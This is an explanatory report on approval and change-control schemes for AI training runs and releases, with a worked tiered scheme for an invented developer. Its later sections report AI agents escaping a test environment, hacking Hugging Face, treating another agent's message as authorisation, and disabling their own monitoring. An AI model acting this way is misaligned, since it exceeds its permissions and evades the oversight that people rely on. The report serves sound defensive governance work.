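| Approver | Expertise | Speed | Independence from the requester | What it is best placed to catch |
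|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | Only the rules it contains | Seconds | High, unless the requester can edit the rules | A missing test or a job over its compute limit |
| Peer | Detailed knowledge of the code and method | Hours | Low | Slips in the set-up |
| Team lead | The project and its deadlines | Hours | Low, since the lead wants the project to succeed | Wasted chips and clashes with other work |
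| Safety or security reviewer outside the project | Misuse, theft and testing | Days | Moderate or high, depending on who sets their pay | Weak tests, loose access and suspicious data |
| Cross-company board | Broad but shallow | Days | Moderate, since the members share a boss | Side effects on other departments |
| Chief executive | The whole business | Hours or days | High towards engineers, none towards their own requests | Risks that a team accepts to meet a deadline |
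| Directors | Usually little technical detail | Weeks, unless a few are on call | Fairly high if they have no job in the company | Recklessness or abuse by senior managers |
| Outside body | Varies, sometimes excellent on testing | Weeks or more | Highest, unless the company chooses and pays it | Faults that everyone inside has come to accept |

Adding a different kind of approver usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. Suppose an engineer wants to fine-tune a model on 5,000 customer conversations and has secretly rewritten 50 of them to favour one supplier. Three colleagues might confirm that the code is correct. A security reviewer who compared the file with the original conversations would find the 50 changes, but might miss a bug that any of the colleagues would spot.

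An AI model can also serve as an automated check. It can read an entire dataset, which no human reviewer has time to do. But an insider who can secretly alter one model may be able to alter the reviewing model too, so the team requesting a change shouldn't control the model that checks it.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the review of dangerous models to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff. The group reads one report on what a model can do and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones.

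The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice or act without it. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions within the group.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors is above them. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks.

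Anthropic gives more formal power to a safety official. Under its scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, both approve each risk report. They also decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

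Anthropic might admit that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but argue that it should proceed because its own models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, approval by two executives is not enough, and the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. The rule makes sense because the argument is tempting and any company in a race could use it.

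At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan. The 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the plan. Its examples are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The policy links them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them has to agree.

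### Does any policy cover the launch of a run?

These procedures do not require a new approval for every training run. Anthropic's risk reports are three to six months apart, so a run could begin and end between two of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy doesn't say which runs are relevant. Google DeepMind's rule applies once a model has reached an alert threshold, by which time its weights already exist.

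OpenAI's framework mainly covers deployment, including that of some agents that only its own staff use. It also covers training when forecasts suggest that an unfinished model could pose a severe risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for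 two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

So the policy did affect training, but only once a very capable model existed. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument about whether a risk is acceptable.

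OpenAI's guidelines apply to starting a run as well as continuing one, according to 卜 (Bu)'s Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. This review is much closer to a change authority for individual runs than anything in the three companies' older policies. But OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines in September and had not finished the framework that would codify them. They also concern frontier reinforcement learning, so pre-training and small fine-tunes would need their own rules.

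### Votes, vetoes and quorums

Giving each reviewer a veto is much stricter than deciding by majority vote. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each recognises half of all dangerous requests and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous requests stopped | Safe requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 0.7% |
| Any of three can veto | 87.5% | 14.3% |
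| Any can veto, but only two take part | 75% | 9.8% |

If three reviewers each independently miss half of all dangerous requests, a majority vote blocks no more of them than a single reviewer would, because two people have to notice the same problem. If any one reviewer can veto, a dangerous request gets through only when all three miss it (0.5³ = 12.5%).

Vetoes cause more false alarms. In a top tier with ten safe requests a year, they would wrongly stop one or two, which the company could probably tolerate. In a lower tier with 1,000 safe requests, they would wrongly stop about 143. Vetoes therefore belong in the top tier, and lower tiers can rely on a single approver plus automated checks.

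Having several reviewers helps less if they aren't independent. Three people who read the same engineer's summary will tend to miss the same things, and they may all stay quiet if they fear the same boss. One reviewer should have separate access to the data and test results.

The last row of the table shows why a board needs a *quorum*, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. A quorum of "any two members" would let a team delay its request until the most sceptical reviewer was on holiday. It is safer to list the required roles and name a deputy for each in advance.

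### Conflicts of interest, dissent and appeals

A reviewer has a conflict of interest if they gain from a particular answer, most clearly when a manager reviews their own project. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI's guidelines hold research leaders accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case of any run they are in charge of. That is a sensible incentive, but a research leader is also one of the reviewers. The overlap does little harm under a veto rule, because the leader can't outvote the others.

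One person holding two of the three roles would matter more. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's job. If that executive also acted as the research reviewer, the three vetoes would become two, and neither would belong to someone responsible only for safety. A scheme should require the company to appoint another independent reviewer whenever it merges two of these roles.

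The staff who support a reviewer can also change, and a veto is much less useful if the person holding it has nobody to examine the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

When outsiders review Anthropic's risk reports, the reviewing organisation, the individuals involved and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Few employees could meet that standard, since AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. A realistic rule for internal reviewers would exclude anyone in the requester's chain of command and anyone whose bonus depends on the launch.

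Reviewers who disagree need a way to record their reasons. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 (Bu) describes them, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. Assigning someone to dissent should help, because nobody has to volunteer to object. The safety office should choose the dissenter, because the training team could pick a friend.

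Objecting in writing also puts an employee at risk. In the autumn of 2026, three safety and alignment employees wrote to OpenAI's board committee and Safety Advisory Group just after the company had dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals, and the way the company communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a disputed event, but a dissent procedure depends on staff believing they can use it safely. A developer could therefore require the directors' consent before anyone dismisses or demotes a recent dissenter.

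A team whose request is refused should be able to appeal to a more independent body, but not to try one approver after another until somebody agrees. A reviewer should also be able to appeal to a higher authority when the decision-maker rejects their warning. OpenAI's framework lets the board committee examine any decision, but doesn't explicitly give the advisory group the right to refer a rejected warning to the committee.

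### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it learned of the test.

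Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI responded to the wider criticism from its former staff by saying it was proud of its safety record.

On paper, a board drawn from two companies is more independent than one whose members all have the same chief executive. That independence didn't help when a team could release a model to users without the board's approval. The test was small, which may be why nobody sent it to the board, but it was still the public's first use of a much more capable model. A rule based on the number of users would also have let the test go ahead without the board's review.

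Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

### When the chief executive is the person to check

Suppose a chief executive asks a trusted engineer to fine-tune the company's strongest model to secretly protect the chief executive's interests, and then deploy it to all staff. The team lead, the safety reviewer and every member of the cross-company board work for the chief executive. At OpenAI, the chief executive could also overrule the advisory group or decide without consulting it. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of two approvers, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if the other, the Responsible Scaling Officer, disagrees.

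A developer can reduce this danger by letting the chief executive refuse any change but never approve a top-tier change alone. The chief executive also shouldn't be able to replace a reviewer while a request is pending. The directors should control the safety reviewer's appointment, pay and dismissal.

Directors need a power they can realistically use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Refusing one training run risks far less than removing a chief executive, so some requests should go to the directors automatically. These include any that would change whose instructions a model follows, weaken the monitoring of senior staff or give executives a version of the model with fewer filters.

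The directors also need information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously and offers more than one recipient. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, so a developer borrowing the procedure should add one.

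*Internal audit* gives directors another source of information. Internal auditors check whether the rest of the company follows its own rules, and under the IIA's professional standards their head answers to the board. They could check that every run in the scheduler's log has an approval, then trace each deployed model's lineage to find any weights that no approved run produced. They wouldn't need to judge whether a model was dangerous. To find a run whose data differed from the request, they would need help from engineers outside the project.

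An audit usually comes after the event, so it can't replace a veto, but it makes a secret run riskier for everyone involved, including the engineer who has to carry it out. Anthropic plans regular internal reviews of how it applies its policy and roughly annual reviews by an outside firm. The outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

If the directors are loyal to the chief executive or benefit from the same plan, only somebody outside the company can act as a check. Public officials have some power to do this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI covering decisions such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume training after an incident. It describes safety as the one narrow area where OpenAI's nonprofit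 kept total control. An attorney general can hold a company to such promises but probably won't know about a particular run while it is happening.

### The rights to see, publish and block

Some outside assessors have close access to a developer's work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

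OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. It covers four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

"Independent oversight" can mean the right to see evidence, publish conclusions or block a decision, and few overseers have all three rights.

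| Overseer | See | Publish | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access for six people | Yes, with narrow redactions | No power announced |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No power announced |
| Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Yes, without disclosing confidential details | No |
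| Anthropic's board and trust | Every approved risk report | Not specified | Only if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Reports on request | Not specified | The board can reverse a decision |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not the same authority. The ECB can make a bank wait before using a new model, and its inspectors have a legal right to be there. An assessor who relies on a company's invitation can lose access when the invitation ends.

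The right to publish still matters because an executive planning to misuse a model has to worry that someone with broad access will find the evidence and reveal it. But a report may appear weeks after a model has reached the whole company, and a redaction could remove the crucial detail.

Giving outsiders a permanent veto also has drawbacks, because they don't bear the consequences of a wrong refusal and a cautious assessor might block everything. A developer could instead let the assessor suspend a top-tier change for up to seven days while the directors consider it. The directors would make the final decision, but they couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them.

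### Secrecy, delay and capture

A handful of vetted outside reviewers would add little to the risk that someone leaks a training method or helps a thief, because many Anthropic employees already read the full risk reports. Companies can reasonably worry about each extra person, but most reviewers don't need the weights. They can read the request, the data records and the test results on a secured computer, without being able to copy them.

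Secrecy can also hide a bad decision, so the person who wants a passage removed shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is sensitive. Under Anthropic's policy, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text of a report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer then comments publicly, including on whether the redactions were justified.

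Delay is a stronger objection to relying on directors. If they met once a quarter, a request would wait about six and a half weeks on average. A committee of three directors on call could answer within days, and would get only a few requests a year if the top tier were well chosen. Each approver should also have a deadline, after which the request passes to a named deputy. Treating silence as approval would let a team get a request approved by sending a reviewer more than they could read.

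The hardest problem is *capture*, where overseers gradually come to share the interests of the people they oversee. Even without bribery, an assessor may soften a report to keep its access, or because its staff hope to work at the company later. Anthropic tries to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies, and its trust has to approve the reviewers. A developer could also sign fixed-term contracts that it can't end early over an unwelcome finding, and wait a set period before hiring anyone who has assessed it. It could rotate assessors too, although each new group would need months to learn how the company's systems work.

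## Enforcing approvals and handling urgent changes

An approval has little force if an engineer can go ahead without it. Often it is only a ticket in a database that isn't connected to the system that makes the change. An AI developer can connect the two so that a training run starts only if it has a matching approval.

### How an approval becomes a lock

The lock needs two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The change request lists the hashes of everything that will go into the run, and the approvers sign that list. The job scheduler then compares the list with what the engineer submits.

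| Item in the signed record | What the scheduler checks |
|---|---|
| Code, including settings and the grading procedure | The hash matches |
| Training data | The hash of every file matches |
| Starting weights | The hash matches, and the weights came from an approved run |
| Compute limit, in chip-hours | The job's running total stays below the limit |
| Tools and network access | The job can reach nothing else |
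| Purpose | Nothing, because only people can judge it |

The limit should be in chip-hours because the scheduler can count them directly, whereas a FLOP figure depends on an estimate of utilisation. Hashing the data takes little compute, even for a very large run. Ten trillion text fragments of about four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which one machine hashing a gigabyte a second would process in about 11 hours. With 100 machines working on separate files, it would take under seven minutes.

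### One launch

Suppose a team wants to use reinforcement learning to make a model better at programming. The team needs 2,000 chips for ten days, or 480,000 chip-hours, and asks for another 40,000 chip-hours to cover crashes.

The team's software calculates the hashes and fills in the record. Each approver opens the files listed there, not a copy the team sent separately, and signs with a key stored on a physical device. When an engineer submits the job, the scheduler checks that the signatures are valid, that they come from the roles the tier requires, that none belongs to the requester, and that the approval hasn't expired. It then recalculates the hashes, and the job doesn't start if anyone has changed even one data file since the signing, including to fix a typo.

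These checks are useless if the team can start the job some other way, so the chips should accept work only from the scheduler. The company can also keep the starting weights encrypted and release the key only to a job with a valid approval.

After 520,000 chip-hours, the scheduler saves a checkpoint and stops the job, whether or not training has finished. It also signs a record linking the new weights to the approval. The release system, which makes models available to users, requires both that record and the separate approval for use, so it rejects weights of unknown origin.

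The scheduler sends a copy of every decision to a log that the team can't alter, on a separate system with its own administrators. Each log entry can contain the hash of the one before, so that editing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Someone with control of the whole log could still rebuild the chain from that point on, but sending the latest hash to internal audit every day would expose the change.

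### One change halfway through

At the end of the sixth day, the team discovers that the grading procedure gives full marks to programs that only look correct. The team writes a better procedure, but it has a different hash, so the old approval doesn't cover it and the scheduler rejects the altered job.

The team files a new request to restart training from a saved checkpoint, using the remaining 232,000 chip-hours. The approvers can concentrate on what has changed, so their review may take only an hour. They should also ask what the model has learned from six days of bad grading, and they may insist on an earlier checkpoint. The compute already used still counts towards the lineage total.

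| Change during the run | Is the approval still valid? |
|---|---|
| Restarting from the job's own last checkpoint after a crash | Yes |
| Using fewer chips or stopping early | Yes |
| Adjusting a setting within a range stated in the record | Yes |
| New data, code, grading procedure or starting weights | No |
| More compute than the limit | No |
| New tools, wider network access or weaker monitoring | No |
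| A new purpose, even if every file stays the same | No |

Engineers can adjust settings within the stated ranges without asking for a signature each time. But an approver who signs a very wide range approves many different runs, most of which nobody has considered.

Events outside the run can also void an approval. OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 (Bu) reports them, call for a plan to pause every affected run when someone finds a problem that could invalidate its safety case, such as a new security hole. According to 凤凰网, they also say a company should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including generating data and grading other models. Signed records would make both tasks much easier, because searching for the faulty model's hash would find every run that had used it.

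### A ticket compared with a lock

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its basic rule for controlling changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to review each proposed change, approve or reject it, document the decision, implement approved changes and keep records. A board that works through tickets can do all of this. NIST's discussion of the rule, in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mentions change advisory boards.

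NIST treats automatic blocking of unapproved changes as an addition to its basic rule. An older version of the text, in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, describes automated mechanisms that "inhibit change until necessary approvals are received". According to Open Security Architecture, a related rule on who may make changes includes automatic enforcement with audit records, which NIST expects for high-impact systems, and *dual authorisation*, which is optional.

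Under the older guidance at STIG Viewer, dual authorisation means that two qualified people must implement a change, and both must be able to tell whether it correctly carries out what the organisation approved. This checks the work after the plan has been approved, so it is different from having two approvers. Knight Capital lacked this check when a technician missed the eighth server. For a training run, comparing hashes automates much of the check, and the developer can require two people only for steps that a hash doesn't cover, such as changing the scheduler's own rules.

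If approvals exist only as tickets, a run that differs from its request can still start, and an auditor may not notice until the weights exist. A lock prevents such a run from starting, but it can't correct a bad plan. The change request at Optus, for example, contained incorrect instructions, and a lock would have enforced them.

### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI lists multi-party approval, encryption and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its central development logs, including for training processes or data that conflict with its public constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Such a search might find an attempt to train a hidden loyalty into a model. But OpenAI's statement is about access to weights and Anthropic's is about records, so neither shows that the company blocks training runs from launching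 without approval.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system with some of the features needed to enforce approvals. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how it centrally tracks research jobs in which a model produces output, including reinforcement learning and tests. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it stops them. When monitoring finds a problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. In that time, 1,000 copies of a model each producing 100 text fragments a second could write 3.5 million fragments.

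As described, this check refuses jobs that somebody has stopped. OpenAI could presumably also use it as an approval lock, to refuse jobs that nobody has approved. The check would be less effective for controlling pre-training, which mostly uses existing text and doesn't need a model to produce output.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is working again. Engineers call this *failing closed*, and it is the right choice for a safety control, but it is expensive. An hour's outage that idled 100,000 chips would cost $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and managers would soon want a bypass. Any bypass needs its own protections, including two people to activate it, an automatic log entry and an expiry time.

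### What a lock leaves exposed

Administrators of the approval system can change its rules or its list of approvers, so the developer should treat these changes as top-tier and require dual authorisation. It should also have different administrators manage the scheduler, the approvers' keys and the log, so that nobody can both admit an unapproved run and erase the evidence. This helps little if one executive can appoint or dismiss all these administrators, which is another reason to involve the directors.

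Approvers who conspire can approve anything, but selecting them at random makes a conspiracy harder to arrange. Suppose 50 people are qualified to review a middle-tier run, and two of them would knowingly approve a dishonest one. If the requester chooses the reviewers, he can pick those two. If the system draws two names at random, the chance of drawing both is 1 in 1,225. The same reviewers should handle any resubmission, because each new draw would give the requester another chance of getting both. Random selection is less useful in the top tier, where few people are qualified, so the developer has to rely more on directors and on outsiders who can read the log.

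A misleading description is harder to deal with, because the files can still match the record. The signatures prove only that the approvers accepted certain files, which they may not have understood, so someone outside the project still has to examine the data itself.

### AI agents as requesters

AI agents that help with research may write code, prepare data and submit jobs, so they will often be the requesters. Each agent should have its own identity in the records, a named employee responsible for its requests, and no access to any approver's key. Two copies of the same model shouldn't count as two people for dual authorisation, since they are likely to miss the same problems.

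Agents can be wrong about what they have permission to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline on a message board the agents had improvised, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that other agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The scheduler should therefore accept only valid signatures as approval, whatever an agent has concluded from its instructions or messages.

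The agents in the Hugging Face incident also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An approval system should therefore not share machines or accounts with the jobs it controls.

Monitoring can't replace approval beforehand. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers who build on its models, warns that an agent may complete an action before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The guide also advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because monitoring can miss problems. Launching a training run and releasing a model surely qualify.

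### The urgent route

An IT emergency board speeds up approval of any urgent change, including one that adds risk. An AI developer can instead base the approval process on whether a change adds or reduces risk. One person may stop a run, withdraw a model or tighten a safeguard, but starting a run, widening access or loosening a safeguard still needs the usual approvers, even when the change is urgent.

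| Action | Who can authorise it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or stopping a run | Any on-call engineer or safety reviewer | The usual approvers review it within three days |
| Withdrawing a model or restoring the last approved version | The on-call safety or operations lead | The usual approvers review it within three days |
| Tightening a filter | The on-call safety lead, from a list of settings approved in advance | The usual approvers review it within three days |
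| Restarting a run, restoring access or loosening a filter | The usual approvers | They sign a new record |
| Starting a new training run | The usual approvers or their deputies, on call | Any emergency permission expires, with a full review by a fixed date |

For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing 100,000 chips for half an hour by mistake would waste about $100,000, so staff will hesitate to pause unless they know the company won't punish them for an honest mistake.

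Restarting needs more care than stopping. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July 2026 after its agents overloaded an internal service for installing software. Staff blocked a known security hole, rebuilt the service and resumed their tests. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board, and by 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about it. A restart request should therefore explain what caused the stop, and the approvers should ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar.

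OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the incident, it paused a whole category of research jobs and decided one by one which could safely resume. Reviewing each job is slower than a general restart, but it keeps one hasty decision from restarting everything. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority for moving to more secure systems.

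It isn't always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. For example, somebody could describe a filter that blocked all criticism of the chief executive as a tightening, because it would make a model refuse more requests. The on-call lead should therefore choose only from settings that others have already reviewed. If staff disagree about whether a change is a tightening, it should go to the usual approvers.

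After an emergency change, a stopped run should stay stopped and a tightened filter should stay in place until the approvers decide. If the filter expired after three days, the developer would have loosened a safeguard without anyone's approval. If the approvers miss the deadline, the matter should go to the directors' on-call committee. The system should, however, remove emergency access automatically, perhaps after 24 hours. Tarleton State University's *CM-3* says that change control should cover both emergency changes and exceptions, and an exception with no end date can easily become permanent.

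### When the urgent fix is a training run

Suppose users find a way to phrase requests that makes a public model give detailed help with a nerve agent, and the filter catches only some of these requests. The lasting fix is to fine-tune the model, which would take less than an hour and cost very little. If the developer treated the whole fix as an emergency change, one engineer could retrain a model used by hundreds of millions of people and release it the same evening.

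The on-call lead can contain the fault by restoring the last approved version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, or by withdrawing the model. This removes much of the urgency, so the team has time to get approval for the fine-tune and, after testing the result, for its use. The team should include test prompts that it didn't use in training, because the model may learn to refuse the known phrasing but still answer a slightly different one.

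Containment may not be enough, because the previous version may have the same fault and withdrawing the model could hurt people if hospitals depend on it. The developer should then shorten the wait but keep the same approval roles. Suppose the tier needs three roles, each with a deputy, and each person has a 90% chance of answering within two hours. If their availability is independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one person answers for every role in that time ((1 − 0.1²)³). The approvers can then allow a small fine-tune with a low compute limit, followed by a gradual release. Permission to use the new model might last 14 days. If the team hasn't completed the full review by then, the developer withdraws the model unless the directors agree in writing to an extension.

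An insider could also use a real emergency to slip in an unrelated change. Reviewers should compare the training data with the fault and reject anything the repair doesn't need. The urgent route should exclude any training meant to change whose instructions a model follows, even training to remove a newly discovered hidden loyalty. In that case, the developer should withdraw the model and go back to weights from before the tampering, because the person responsible may be among those offering to fix it.

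## A worked approval scheme for one developer

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 100,000 chips, 2,000 employees and a public chatbot. Its staff launch 20,000 jobs a quarter, and 950 of those jobs need individual review. These numbers are assumptions, as are the cut-offs, deadlines and reviewers' hours given below. A real developer would replace them with figures from its own records.

### The four tiers

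Tier 1 contains standard changes, Tiers 2 and 3 normal changes, and Tier 4 major changes. An emergency change keeps its tier but takes the urgent route.

| Assumed rules | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added to the lineage since its last full review | Under 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ to 7.7 × 10²⁴ | Over 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Expected capability | No higher than a fully reviewed reference model on any test of dangerous abilities | Up to three points higher | More than three points higher, or the data could add a dangerous ability | Could cross a capability threshold, or nobody can rule that out |
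| Who gets a new model or new behaviour | Only the requesting team | Other staff, without autonomous tools | A pilot group of agents, vetted outside testers, or existing users receiving an update | Agents across the company, new customers, the public, or anyone who downloads the weights |
| Approvers | The scheduler, under a procedure approved in advance | One reviewer from outside the team | Two reviewers drawn at random, one of them from safety or security | The heads of research, safety and security, each with a veto |
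| Evidence | Files and settings match the procedure | Purpose, data source, compute limit and rollback plan | The same, plus data samples, a capability forecast and a security plan | The same, plus a safety case, a dissent report, hold points and conditions for use |
| Time limit for a decision | One minute | One working day | Three working days | Ten working days |

If the criteria put a change in different tiers, the highest one applies. A run of only 10²² FLOP is therefore a Tier 4 change if it might produce a model that crosses a weapons threshold. No request is approved by default. If reviewers miss a deadline, the request goes to their deputies.

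Larkfield classifies a run by the compute limit in the request, because actual use is hard to predict. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports that on an 800-chip cluster one Japanese project used to develop language models, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of the chip time, largely because engineers set a generous limit and stopped once further training seemed pointless. A team that requests far more than it needs may land in a higher tier, so it has good reason to estimate carefully.

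Some changes have a minimum tier, even if the table puts them in a lower one. Training that starts from a model above a capability threshold is at least Tier 2, and a new grading procedure is at least Tier 3.

Changes to safeguards, monitoring or the approval system are never standard, however small they look. If they were, an insider could turn off a log under a standard procedure and hide whatever they did next. Maintenance on a safeguard or a monitoring tool is at least Tier 2, and anything that weakens one is at least Tier 3. Every change to the approval system is Tier 4.

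Tier 4 also covers the changes described earlier that go to the directors automatically, such as training meant to change whose instructions a model follows. These changes also need the consent of the directors' on-call committee.

### Five requests

| Request | Compute | Capability | Audience | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a small experiment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tune a model on virus laboratory records | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
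| Launch a frontier pre-training run | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Add a line to the chatbot's system prompt | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Open an internal model to all staff agents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher wants to repeat last week's experiment with a new random seed, the starting number for the random choices in training. The job needs one eight-chip server for 12 hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The scheduler confirms that the code, data and starting weights are unchanged and only the seed differs, then starts the job and logs it. If the job crashes, the researcher can relaunch it without asking anyone. This avoids many pointless requests. On the Japanese cluster, 16.9% of jobs failed, mostly early, and those failed jobs together used only 0.3% of the chip time.

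The next request comes from a team that wants to fine-tune a mid-sized model on 3,000 records from virus laboratories so that it can answer technicians' questions. The job would use 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and cost less than $10, and only the team would use the result. But the data could give the model a dangerous ability, so the request goes to Tier 3. The scheduler sends it there because the person in charge of Larkfield's datasets labelled the records as sensitive when they arrived. The requester can't change the label, and the scheduler treats unlabelled data as sensitive.

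The two reviewers read a sample of the records and ask whether technicians need all of them. They approve the run on condition that the team removes 200 records about making viruses spread more easily, keeps the weights in an isolated environment and runs the biology tests afterwards. The team needs a separate approval for use before it can give the model to technicians.

The frontier run would use 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough compute for Tier 4, and the forecast also can't rule out crossing a threshold. The team files its request several weeks before it needs the chips. Besides the facts for reviewers described earlier, Larkfield asks for two more from Belfield's list: the steps taken against data poisoning and the plan for monitoring risks during the run. A colleague writes the dissent report, the team answers it, and each of the three approvers can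 then refuse the run or add hold points.

The approval has to cover restarts, because large runs stop often. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 4,864 chips at ByteDance that went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. Larkfield's approval covers a restart with identical files, but a bug fix changes the code, so it needs a new signature. The approvers therefore allow a debugging period, limited to 1% of the run's compute, in which an on-call reviewer from outside the team can sign each code fix within the hour. The data, the starting weights and the limits stay fixed.

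An engineer then asks to add one line to the chatbot's system prompt, telling it to keep answers under 100 words. This involves no training, but it changes the chatbot's behaviour for all its existing users, so it is a Tier 3 change. Larkfield makes the two exceptions suggested earlier, putting spelling corrections in Tier 1 and political instructions in Tier 4.

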